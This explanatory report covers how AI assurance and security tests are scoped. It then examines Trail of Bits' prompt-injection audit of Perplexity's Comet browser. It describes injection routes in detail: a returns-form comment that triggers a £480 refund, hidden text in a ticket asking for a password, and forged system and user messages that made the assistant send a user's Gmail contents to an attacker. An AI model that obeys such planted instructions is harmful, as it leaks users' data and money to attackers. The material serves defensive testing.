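# How commercial AI assurance and security work is scoped, and how it differs from academic model evaluation

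## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance is work by an assessor that gives someone else justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Security firms, testing firms, accountants and certification bodies sell it, and those who rely on it include customers, regulators, investors and insurers. University researchers also evaluate AI systems, often with similar techniques, but they write for readers in general and have no client.

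Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about accounts, fees and loans. The chatbot runs on a language model that the bank rents from a developer, and it can look up a customer's balance. The bank hires a penetration tester to search for exploitable weaknesses within a fixed number of days, such as a way for an outsider to make the chatbot reveal somebody else's balance. The tester might try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as a document a customer uploads. A performance tester checks how often the chatbot gets the fees right, and whether it does worse when people misspell words or write in Polish.

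An auditor takes a claim the bank has made, such as that staff review every complaint about the chatbot within two days, and checks whether the records support it. A certifier checks the bank or the chatbot against published requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and grants or withholds a certificate. Rather than study this bank, an academic would probably ask whether chatbots built on a certain kind of model share a weakness, and whether a proposed defence works on models other than the ones its inventors tried.

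A favorable finding from one of these people is weak evidence of what the others would find. For example, a bank can hold a certificate for how it manages AI and still run a chatbot that misquotes the overdraft fee one time in twenty.

### The parts of an engagement

The accounting profession has a general standard for this kind of work, ISAE 3000 (Revised), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It is not specific to AI and covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information, such as whether a company complied with a law. National bodies publish their own versions. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2015) keeps the international definitions, and the New Zealand External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000* (2026)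 keeps them with some local additions.

Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the bank, answers for what is being examined. The assessor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users make decisions based on the report. The engaging party hires the assessor and agrees the terms; this is often the bank, but it can be a separate party. XRB forbids the assessor to be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The bank can be an intended user, but not the only one.

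That last rule excludes a good deal of AI testing. If only the bank's own security staff will read a penetration test, the test is not an assurance engagement in the accountants' sense. XRB still lets the two sides apply the standard's principles then, provided the report restricts its use to the responsible party. Outside readers seem to be growing in number. *One year on* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, lists investors who want assurance evidence before they buy, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams who write AI governance into contracts.

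The next two parts are the subject matter and the criteria. The subject matter is whatever the assessor or the bank measures, such as the accuracy of the chatbot's answers about fees. The criteria are the standards used to measure it. XRB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. Different criteria can give different results for the same subject matter. In XRB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another uses the number of repeat purchases in the following three months.

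In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the bank does the measuring, reports, for example, that 97% of answers were correct, and asks the assessor to check the figure. In a direct engagement, the assessor does the measuring. A firm that sends its own test questions to the chatbot is doing something much closer to a direct engagement. The standard is less helpful for this work because its detailed requirements address attestation, and XRB leaves assessors to adapt them.

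Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The assessor may interview staff, inspect records, watch a process, or redo a calculation, and must weigh evidence that contradicts the bank's claim as well as evidence that supports it. XRB acknowledges that much of this evidence will be persuasive rather than conclusive. The assessor then states the conclusion in a written report. The assessor may also award a symbol or badge, but only if the report is readily available alongside it.

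### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

For reasonable assurance, the assessor works until the risk of wrongly approving a materially false claim is acceptably low, and then gives an opinion in positive form. For the bank, it might read:

> In our opinion, the chatbot's answers about fees complied, in all material respects, with the bank's accuracy policy from January to March.

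This takes a lot of work because the assessor has to judge where errors are likely and design tests to match. Suppose the bank relies on a control, such as a weekly staff review of chatbot transcripts. To rely on it too, the assessor needs evidence that the reviews work, not just confirmation from staff that they happen.

For limited assurance the assessor does less, accepts more risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form:

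> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the chatbot's answers materially breached the policy.

How much a reader should rely on this wording depends on how thorough the assessor was. XRB allows limited assurance to range from a little more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance, so the same wording can cover a very wide range. It therefore requires the report to describe the work done, ordinarily in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would, and to state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

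With agreed-upon procedures there is no opinion at all. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), client and assessor settle a list of procedures, the assessor carries them out, and the report gives the factual results:

> We put the 200 agreed questions to the chatbot on 3 March and found that 188 answers matched the bank's published fee table.

The reader decides whether 188 is good enough. IAASB includes a sample report on a company's purchasing, in which the assessor examines 37 contracts worth more than $25,000 each and finds that 36 went out to competitive bidding. Management says the remaining contract, worth $65,000, did not because of an emergency, and the assessor reports this explanation without judging it. The assessor also does not vouch for the choice of procedures. The client acknowledges that they suit the purpose, but an assessor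 who knows they are unsuitable must decline the work.

The services also differ in who chooses the tests. In an assurance engagement, the assessor decides which tests to do and how many, and may have to add procedures when something unexpected turns up. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the list stays fixed unless both sides amend it. Security testing of AI looks more like the second arrangement, since the client and testers agree on targets and limits beforehand in a statement of work and rules of engagement. But a security firm's "finding" is a documented weakness with a severity rating and a recommended fix, and the rating is a judgement. The IAASB uses "finding" for objectively verifiable facts and excludes opinions and recommendations. A typical penetration test report therefore fits neither standard, and a reader who treats it as an assurance opinion misunderstands what the testers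 agreed to do.

XRB also limits how far clients can narrow the examination. If the bank proposes limits so tight that the assessor expects to reach no conclusion, the assessor must normally refuse the job as an assurance engagement. If the limitation appears later and its effect could be material, the assessor either qualifies the conclusion with an "except for" or declines to give one, and may withdraw. The bank also cannot drop the questions about loans just because the first week's results were bad. A change of terms needs a reasonable justification, and even then the assessor may not disregard the evidence from that week. If the claim is wrong throughout, the assessor gives an adverse conclusion.

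### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network that the bank rents. The system is the whole product, which includes the model, the bank's documents, the tool that looks up balances, the permissions on that tool, and the filters that block certain questions and answers. Tests of one can mislead about the other. A chatbot whose model resists nearly every attempt at manipulation will still leak balances if the look-up tool never checks who is asking, while a model with a known weakness may do no harm in a chatbot that has no access to accounts. The developer's test results therefore leave most of the bank's questions unanswered, and the bank's results are of limited use to a hospital that rents the same model.

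Both can also change. If the developer replaces the model or the bank rewrites its instructions to it, earlier results no longer describe the current product. XRB suggests including a similar warning in reports on internal controls, because a control that worked last year may fail when conditions change. For an AI system, the scope needs to specify at least a version and a date.

What an assessor can find out depends on access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what outside assessors may need to see:

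- the requirements that set the limits of the system's functions and use
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it
- the documents that describe how the organisation governs it

Some services require full access to the model's inner workings, while others require only documentation. Our imaginary bank could hand over its chat logs and policies right away, but the model's parameters belong to the developer, and the bank may never have seen them.

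### Internal, contracted and independent assessors

An internal assessor works for the bank or the developer, while a contracted assessor works for an outside firm that one of them pays. Independence means freedom from interests that could bias the conclusion, and paying an outsider does not by itself secure it. Under ISAE 3000, the bank may choose and pay the firm that examines it, but the firm must identify threats to its independence and remove them, reduce them to an acceptable level, or withdraw. XRB groups these threats as self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. For example, a firm that tests chatbot filters it designed faces a self-review threat. New Zealand also requires the report to disclose any other relationship between the assessor and the client. For agreed-upon procedures, IAASB does not always require independence, and its sample letter to a client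 includes wording for an assessor who need not be independent.

Internal teams usually know the product better than outsiders do, and they can test it every day. An outsider's independence does not make up for these advantages. The UK government sees third parties as useful for verifying claims independently and for serving firms that lack the skills in house. It adds that, for the public, who does the assurance matters as much as the process.

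### What academic evaluation aims at

Academic researchers aim to make claims that hold beyond one customer and that other people can check. A researcher who studies prompt injection typically tests several models on a fixed set of tasks, publishes the tasks and the scoring rule, and reports a measure such as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work under a stated procedure. Other researchers can then rerun the test, or show that the result no longer holds when the attacker tries harder. Because the benchmark is meant to be general, it leaves out details of particular deployments, such as the bank's look-up tool and fee table.

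Assurance work has its own form of checking, but it is private. XRB expects the engagement file to let another assessor, with no previous experience of the engagement, understand the work and the main decisions. Firms ordinarily keep these files for at least five years, but the public cannot read them. The report itself may restrict who can use it, and an agreed-upon procedures report must include a warning that it may not be suitable for other purposes. These limits are acceptable when a bank is deciding whether to launch a particular chatbot, but they mean that even a hundred such reports may add very little to what anyone else knows about chatbots.

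### The British market and its obstacles

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 estimates that 524 companies in Britain sell AI assurance, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what they produce, less what they buy in to produce it). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which explains it in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Most of the 524 also do other work. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, reports that 84 are specialists, which account for about £360 million of the £1.01 billion. Whittaker's *AI assurance* compares the 84 with the 17 specialists that a government study found in 2023.

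These figures are less reliable than they appear. The roadmap also counts 161 UK-based assurance firms, but does not reconcile that number with the 524. It forecasts a market of £18.8 billion in 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reported an earlier official projection of £6.5 billion for the same year. The newer forecast is nearly three times as large, and it depends mostly on assumptions about AI adoption. In September 2026 techUK was still quoting the 2024 figures.

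The UK government has more recent figures for the neighbouring cyber security sector. Its *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts the sector's gross value added at about £9.1 billion. The part that protects AI systems is very small. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 such firms in the UK, 14 of them specialists.

The first of the four obstacles the roadmap names is quality. Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, because technical standards are still developing and no body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, certifies competence in AI assurance. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report according to which as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. This is the accountants' problem of criteria again, and it seems the most serious of the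 four, since an assessor without settled criteria can be thorough and independent and still be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

Skilled people are also scarce, because the work requires some mixture of machine learning, law and governance that no standard course teaches. Assessors can struggle to get information because clients fear exposing commercial secrets, or don't know what an assessor needs and worry about handing over too much. The last obstacle is to innovation, where the government found weak incentives to invest and few places where developers and assessors can work together on new methods.

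It judged the market too immature for certifying assurance processes or accrediting assurance firms to deliver their full benefit, and warned that certifying processes now could suggest a consensus on method that does not exist. It chose to start with the people who do assurance, through a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework and map what information assessors need. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund.

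Progress since then has been modest. In January 2026, the government put £10.5 million into a centre at the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, according to *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement in government-backed AI assurance* (Horton, 2026). The consortium followed in June, with BCS as its chair. By late September, techUK was describing the code, the framework and the map as work under way, and asking what the innovation fund should prioritise as it opened for applications. The government had planned the fund's first round for the spring.

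## How security firms write the scope of an AI test

A company that buys a security test of its AI system normally agrees to two sets of terms before the work starts. The statement of work sets out what the testers will examine, how long they have and what they will deliver. The rules of engagement specify which targets they may attack, at what hours and by what methods, and whom they must call if something breaks.

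Contracts for AI tests are mostly private, but security firms describe their services in data sheets and on web pages. These sales documents are good evidence of what a client can buy, but not of how well the testing works. For example, Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* includes the company's own comparison table, which lists working attack code as part of every Trail of Bits engagement but only "sometimes" part of its competitors' work.

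### What a client can buy

*AI Red Teaming*, by the American firm Praetorian, describes the three kinds of engagement the firm sells. In a penetration test, the testers look for the most important weaknesses in an application built on a language model. This suits companies that are just starting to test AI formally. In "attack path mapping", they examine how several weaknesses combine into something worse. In a red team operation, they go after the client's most sensitive AI assets, such as the model itself, while trying to avoid detection. Praetorian recommends red team operations to frontier developers and to companies that run a lot of their own AI hardware. The engagements last from two to twelve weeks.

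A client can easily buy the wrong kind of test. A penetration test may find many weaknesses without showing whether the security staff would notice an intruder. A red team that gets in through the first weakness it tries has little reason to look for others.

Bishop Fox, another American firm, divides its work into phases instead. Its *AI & LLM Security Testing* describes a core phase that combines attacks on the language model with ordinary tests of the web application around it. The cloud set-up test, red team exercise and retest are optional. If a client buys only the core phase, Bishop Fox may therefore test its AI system without checking the system's cloud permissions.

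Praetorian bases its penetration test on the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Such lists strongly influence scope, so it matters how OWASP compiles this one. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the latest ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents counted for the rest. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though few of the incidents involved it. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few attacks succeed and get recorded. The low numbers could also mean that victims don't notice these attacks, or that practitioners overrate the risk.

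The list covers models as components of an application. For models that can call tools, keep memories between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, OWASP refers readers to a separate list for agents. A test scoped only as "against the OWASP Top 10" may therefore use the wrong list.

### From the first call to the statement of work

A fictional example illustrates the rest of the process. An online kitchen equipment shop has a support agent built on a rented language model. The agent chats with customers, reads their records and issues refunds. It may refund up to £100 on its own, but a human supervisor must approve larger amounts. The shop wants a security test before the Christmas rush.

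Scoping starts with the objective. Schellman, an American audit and certification firm, published six scoping questions that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, later republished. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) says most clients start out wanting a report because somebody has asked them for one. It suggests they instead ask what the worst outcome would be for their use of AI, then work with the testers to simulate it. For the shop, the worst outcomes are that a customer sees somebody else's record or gets money the shop doesn't owe.

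The scope next lists the assets. Bishop Fox collects the target application, credentials, access requirements and architecture diagrams before it starts, and holds a meeting between the client's staff, an engagement manager and an AI security specialist. The list also needs to specify versions. *AI security testing*, a free guide from OWASP AI Exchange, tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product.

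The security firm and the client then agree on how much access the testers get. In a black-box test, the testers get only what an outsider would have, which for the shop is a chat window. With credentials, they can log in as customers and check whether one account can reach another's data. With the source code and the model's instructions, they can read how the refund tool determines what to pay. Testers with more access usually find more problems per day because they spend less time guessing. Black-box testing gives a better idea of what an outsider could do in the same time, though a real attacker may have much longer.

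OWASP AI Exchange bases the scope of a test on the attacker the client worries about. Its example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers assume nobody will steal the model, so they work without its parameters. They first look for misleading pictures using only the model's outputs, and find none that would do harm. But the assumed attacker is an experienced machine learning expert with several days to spare, and a database of horses and their ages is available. The testers therefore train their own copy of the model, develop attacks against the copy, and find one that makes the real model give a harmful wrong answer. The system fails the test, but it would have passed if the scope had specified black-box access and a single afternoon.

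When a client rents its model, the test excludes some parts of the system. Schellman first asks whether the client uses an established provider's API (the connection through which an application sends requests to a model). If so, the provider is responsible for securing that connection and its own network. The client still has to protect its access keys, check how its application displays the model's answers, and monitor usage so that an attacker can't run up a huge bill. If the client hosts an open model itself, Schellman adds protecting the model to the work. If the client trained or fine-tuned the model, the testers should also examine the training data and whether it can leak.

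The shop can reasonably exclude a provider's model from the targets, since it can't repair the model. But the shop's own agent uses that model, and the shop is responsible for how the agent behaves when someone manipulates the model. A good exclusion would rule out attacks on the provider's servers and keep in scope everything the agent does with the model's output.

The time limit strongly affects the scope. Trail of Bits lists two public reviews of AI software. It spent four person-weeks on YOLOv7, an image recognition model, and two on SafeTensors, a file format for storing models. With so little time, the order of the tests matters a lot, and the first guess is often wrong. Bishop Fox therefore reviews its test plan after about 10% of the fieldwork, adjusts it, and shows it to the client before making it final. It then reports progress every week. This flexibility is useful, but it means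 the original statement of work may not describe what the testers ended up doing.

### Permission and stopping

Testers do things that would be crimes without permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers, even when it is well intentioned. Testers therefore need written permission that lists the systems and dates, from somebody entitled to give it.

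The shop can give permission only for what it controls. It can't authorise an attack on the company that processes its card payments or on the developer that rents out the model. Providers often set their own conditions. Microsoft, for instance, requires any penetration test of its systems to follow its published rules of engagement. If the shop runs its agent on Microsoft's cloud, the testers must follow those rules as well as the shop's.

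Bishop Fox agrees rules of engagement with the client before testing, but its data sheet does not list what they normally contain. For an agent that handles money, the rules should at least cover when to stop the test. The shop tells its testers to stop and telephone if they see a real customer's data, if a real payment goes out, or if the live site slows down. These rules matter more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may take a step that neither the tester nor the client planned. In some tests of frontier models, agents have reached outside companies' systems.

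The shop and its testers end up with this scope:

| Item | What the shop and the testers agreed (invented) |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether a customer using the chat can see another customer's record or get a refund the shop does not owe |
| Target | A test copy of the agent, version 4.2, with the live model version, instructions and tools, and made-up customers |
| Access | Two customer accounts and an architecture diagram; no source code |
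| Methods | Manipulation of the agent through the chat; ordinary web attacks on the chat page |
| Excluded | The developer's servers; the card processor; the returns system, which a warehouse contractor runs |
| Time | Ten working days, office hours only |
| Stop and call | Real customer data, a real payment, or a slowdown on the live site |
| Output | A report with severity ratings, and one retest within 60 days |

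It looks sensible, and many clients would sign it.

### Writing up a finding

For prompt injection tests, OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with known attacks and adapting them to the product. For a car dealer's chatbot, that might mean trying to make it quote a price. Each attack gets an automatic check for success where possible. In one of the guide's examples, a support ticket contains white text on a white background telling the agent to fetch the main database password. The check is whether the agent calls the password tool and then any tool that sends data out. It doesn't depend on the agent's reply, which is sensible because an agent can write a refusal and still make the call.

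The attacks should go through the same filters as real customers' messages, and the testers should run each one several times because a language model can respond differently to the same words. They should also confirm that the agent still serves honest customers, because an agent that refuses every refund would be secure but useless.

When an attack works, the testers write it up as a finding. Trail of Bits gives every finding a severity, a difficulty and a scenario showing how somebody would exploit it. Praetorian provides step-by-step instructions for reproducing it, and for the more advanced engagements adds proof of exploitation and a diagram of the chain of attack. In the shop's report, one finding reads:

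> **Duplicate refund through chat.** A customer who insists that an earlier refund never arrived can get the agent to pay it again. This worked in 14 of 50 attempts on version 4.2. A tester can reproduce it by logging in as test customer A, opening the order from 3 May, and pasting the message in Appendix B. The recommended fix is to make the refund tool reject any order that already has a refund.

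The "14 of 50" success count is the least traditional part. Exploits of ordinary software flaws tend to work every time or not at all, but OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often an attack on a language model succeeds. At a 28% success rate, an attacker who can retry for free needs about four attempts on average, so the rate offers less protection than it may seem to.

The guide also gives little weight to a system's resistance to slightly altered versions of an attack. Tools for generating variations are easy to get, so this resistance mostly deters casual attackers.

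### How testers rate severity

To rate a flaw's severity, most security firms start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Praetorian uses the current version, 4.0. The tester answers standard questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet and whether the attack needs special conditions, an account or some action by a victim. Other questions cover how badly the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system and of other systems connected to it. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

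Anyone with an ordinary customer account can trigger the duplicate refund over the internet, and it does limited harm to the integrity of the shop's records. Its CVSS score is 5.3, or medium. CVSS has no metric for whether the software can act on its own, so a tester could score a web form with a similar flaw the same way.

OWASP has tried to fix this with a scheme for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. The tester starts with the CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as how freely it acts without approval and how powerful its tools are. The formula is:

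> Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection proven in realistic conditions.

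The shop's agent, for example, scores 1 each for paying refunds without approval, acting on instructions in ordinary language, and behaving unpredictably with weak guardrails. It scores 0.5 each for its limited tools, its narrow use of context, its patchy logs and its memory within a single conversation. It does not change identity, work with other agents or modify itself, so it scores 0 for those. The sum is 5, and the uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.3. With weak mitigation the final score is 7.6, which raises the finding from medium to high.

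This captures something real, but I would not lean on the number, a reader might reasonably object, and OWASP partly agrees.

OWASP tells users to compare severity bands rather than decimals and never to average scores. It describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on among themselves. OWASP also calls the CVSS score a floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, so strong mitigation lowers the duplicate refund's score to 5.1, below its CVSS score.

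A bigger problem is that AIVSS rates nearly everything as serious. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three cases critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP picked dangerous scenarios and assumed weak mitigation, so ratings of real findings may vary more. But if all of a team's findings are rated critical or high, the ratings won't help it much in deciding what to fix first.

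The scheme is more useful for showing where to fix the problem. CVSS gives a low score, 2.1, to a case in which an attacker slowly shifts an online assistant's goal over many conversations. The score rises to 7.1 under the scheme because of the agent's features, such as its long-term memory, its unpredictable answers and its ability to change its own goal. OWASP therefore favors restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, over patching the original flaw.

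### Why a jailbreak may rank below a data leak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose the shop's testers use one to get the agent to write an obscene poem, and also find a message that makes it reveal another customer's address. The address leak is the more serious finding, although the poem would attract more publicity.

Microsoft's severity classification rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains. A flaw that lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important, one level down, if the victim has to click on something. The leaked address would be critical. The poem is a content issue, and Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of those. It only decides whether they are in scope for investigation. Getting the agent to reveal its hidden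 instructions doesn't count as a vulnerability either.

Microsoft (2023) introduced these classes to supplement its general scheme, which it said already covered many of the flaws an AI system can have. The classes fit some cases badly. The duplicate refund, for example, harms the shop rather than another user, so somebody would have to decide whether it belongs in the critical class or falls outside the table.

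Business Standard's *Explained* points out that the ranking also depends on what other systems the model can reach. The trick that produced the poem would deserve a much higher rating if it also produced refunds.

Frontier developers worry instead that a jailbreak could let someone use their model to attack third parties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability score matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores 0 for capability if that person could buy the same service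 on the black market. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. Anthropic has published its own draft with nearly the same four measures. SecurityBrief UK reports that the ratings in Anthropic's draft run from "informational" to "critical".

### The retest, and what it leaves out

After the shop repairs its agent, the testers try the original attacks again. They confirm that the refund tool now rejects orders that already have a refund and that the address no longer leaks. Bishop Fox sells this retest as an option, along with an updated letter that the client can show to regulators or partners. Trail of Bits includes a retest in its standard package.

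Three weeks later, a customer sends back a £40 toaster. He writes in the comments box of the returns form that a supervisor has inspected the item and approved a £480 refund. The warehouse contractor's system passes the comment to the agent, which mistakes it for a note from staff and calls the refund tool, which pays out the £480.

The testers had asked for refunds above £100 in 300 different ways, and the model had refused every time. Their report was accurate, but they had asked only in the chat, because the returns system was out of scope and the test copy contained no return comments. The £100 limit existed only in the model's instructions, and the refund tool would pay whatever the agent requested. Anyone with access to the source code could have seen this in a few minutes.

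An advisory in SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that this is a general weakness of AI security testing. Tests show that a model refused a request, and managers conclude that the system would have blocked it. But a document search may fetch files the user has no right to see, even if the model's answer doesn't reveal them, and a tool may accept calls that the model has not yet made. The advisory recommends assuming that the model will do what the attacker asks and checking whether anything else stops the action. It also criticises reports that list vulnerabilities by type of attack, since an auditor can't tell from them which controls were tested and found to work. It recommends new tests whenever the model, its data sources or its tools change.

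The criticism seems right about the shop, but less so about the full range of tests that firms sell. Bishop Fox's core phase covers insecure tool use and ordinary authorisation flaws, so it should reveal a missing limit on a refund tool. Whether the testers reach those checks depends on the access and time the client has paid for.

OWASP gives similar guidance. The leaders of its Top 10 project say, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the system so that nothing important breaks when somebody does fool the model. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that, under the new list, hidden instructions should never be the only control on what a user may do, as they were for the shop's £100 limit.

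OWASP AI Exchange turns this into specific steps for testers. They should try prompt injection through every route by which outside text reaches the agent, including documents and tool output. They should also send requests straight to the tools, bypassing the model, and query the document search directly with different users' credentials. If the search returns a file that the user may not see, the search fails the test, whatever the model does next. At the shop, the testers would have sent the refund tool a request for £480, and it would have paid.

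The guide also tells testers to set their minimum coverage before they start: which layers of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. They must report anything they leave out as a finding. Under this rule, the shop's report would have had two more entries, both marked "not tested", for text arriving through the returns system and for the refund tool's own limits.

That would not have stopped the £480 refund by itself, because the shop might have read the two entries and still launched on schedule. Testers who have never heard of the returns system also can't report skipping it, which is a good reason to map every source of outside text before agreeing on exclusions. And if the shop's business partners receive only a letter confirming that the testers retested the agent and found the problems fixed, they won't know that the returns system was left out.

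## A security audit of an AI browser: Trail of Bits and Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. Its sidebar has an assistant that can read the page on screen, search the user's browsing history, and click and type much as a person would. The assistant takes in outside text from every page it reads, whereas the online shop's agent received it through a returns form that nobody had tested.

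Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test these AI features before launch. The testing the firm has made public dates from April 2025, and Comet came out that summer. Trail of Bits published its account of the work, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

### Two trust zones

The testers began by building a threat model with the firm's TRAIL process, which they adapted to machine learning. They divided the product into trust zones, groups of components that deserve the same degree of trust, and traced the data crossing between zones. These crossings matter because the receiving zone may accept data it should have checked.

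Comet's two main zones are the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, which are small files that keep someone logged in to an email account or a bank. The servers host the chat and the assistant's working sessions.

The assistant's tools connect the two. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity and Purdue University, describes the loop that browser agents generally follow. The user's request goes to the service that runs the model. The model picks a tool, such as one that opens a page, and the browser runs it and sends back the result. The model reads the result and picks the next tool, sometimes repeating this hundreds of times in one task.

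Comet sends web pages written by strangers from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, where they join the same session as the user's request. The servers send commands back, and the browser carries them out with the user's cookies. The assistant needs both transfers to work, but together they give anyone who can write a web page a chance to steer a browser that is logged in to someone else's email.

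Ordinary browsers guard against this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data on another. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a rival browser, explain that the policy is useless here because the assistant acts with the user's full privileges. When the assistant opens the user's mailbox, there is no foreign script for the policy to block.

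### Four techniques and one goal

All the exploits that Trail of Bits describes start the same way: the user asks for a summary of a page that an attacker controls. They also share a goal, which is to send the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. The testers found four techniques for getting there:

- Summarisation instructions: the page explains how to summarise it, and the assistant often complied because the user had asked for a summary.
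- Fake security mechanisms: the page presents the harmful step as a safety check, such as one of the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.
- Fake system instructions: the page contains text formatted to look like orders from the assistant's operator.
- Fake user requests: the page contains text formatted to look like something the user typed.

The testers combined these into five exploits. In the simplest, the attacker writes a page that falsely presents its text as split across several web addresses and tells the assistant to collect the pieces. One address redirects to Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and the assistant treats the emails as part of the article. It then sends everything it collected to an address the attacker controls. Another exploit uses two pages. The first contains text, written as if by the user, that gives permission to share personal information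 with a certain website. The second, on that website, contains a request for the information.

The two kinds of forged message worked because Comet's assistant often failed to identify who had written each part of its input. The other two techniques are closer to ordinary fraud, because the page gives a plausible reason for an odd request.

Trail of Bits says that other agents with access to logged-in accounts face similar attacks. Its *threat modeling* page lists separate research in which the firm exploited weak isolation in several AI browsers, with results ranging from false information to data leaking between sites.

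Trail of Bits made five recommendations based on the audit. Companies should map trust boundaries before they deploy a product, and attack it regularly with a growing library of prompt injections. They should keep the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside content at separate levels of trust. They should validate and monitor what goes into an AI system as they would any other untrusted input, and give an agent only the permissions its job requires.

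That last recommendation looks the most valuable because it still helps when nobody recognises the attack. Summarising an article doesn't require Gmail, and if the assistant had been unable to open the mailbox during a summary, all five exploits would have failed, however persuasive the page. Chaikin and Sahib argue for much the same restriction. It would make these browsers somewhat less convenient, since people choose them partly so that an assistant can move between their accounts.

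### What a working exploit proves

A single working exploit is enough to show that a web page can make the assistant leak email. It also tests the whole chain at once. The model followed the page's instructions, the browser opened the mailbox, and nothing stopped the data from leaving. That gives a company about to launch a browser enough reason to fix the problem.

Trail of Bits does not report the exploits' success rate, the number of attempts, the techniques that failed, the version of the assistant or any severity ratings. An attack that works half the time can produce the same video as one that works once in 200 attempts. The difference may not matter much to an attacker who can put a page in front of thousands of people, but anyone trying to measure whether a fix has helped needs to know the success rate.

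Such a demonstration can be fragile. One exploit included a fake system message that threatened the assistant with shutdown and contained three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded, with some surprise, that the exploit depends on the misspellings.

If the testers had spelled the message correctly, the assistant would have rejected it, and they might have counted that in Comet's favour. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a nearly identical one may succeed. A successful retest is also poor evidence of a fix. If the original text stops working, Perplexity may have fixed the weakness, or it may have changed something unrelated that affected the result as much as the spelling did.

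Chance could also explain part of the result. If the attack worked half the time regardless of spelling, testing each version once would produce a success with the mistakes and a failure without them a quarter of the time. The testers probably tried each version more than once, but they did not publish the kind of counts that academic researchers use to rule out chance.

### Perplexity's benchmark

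Trail of Bits refers readers to a Perplexity blog post and the BrowseSafe paper, which appeared in November 2025, for the company's response to the findings. The paper's central test is narrower than the audit. It measures whether a detector can tell if a given web page contains a prompt injection.

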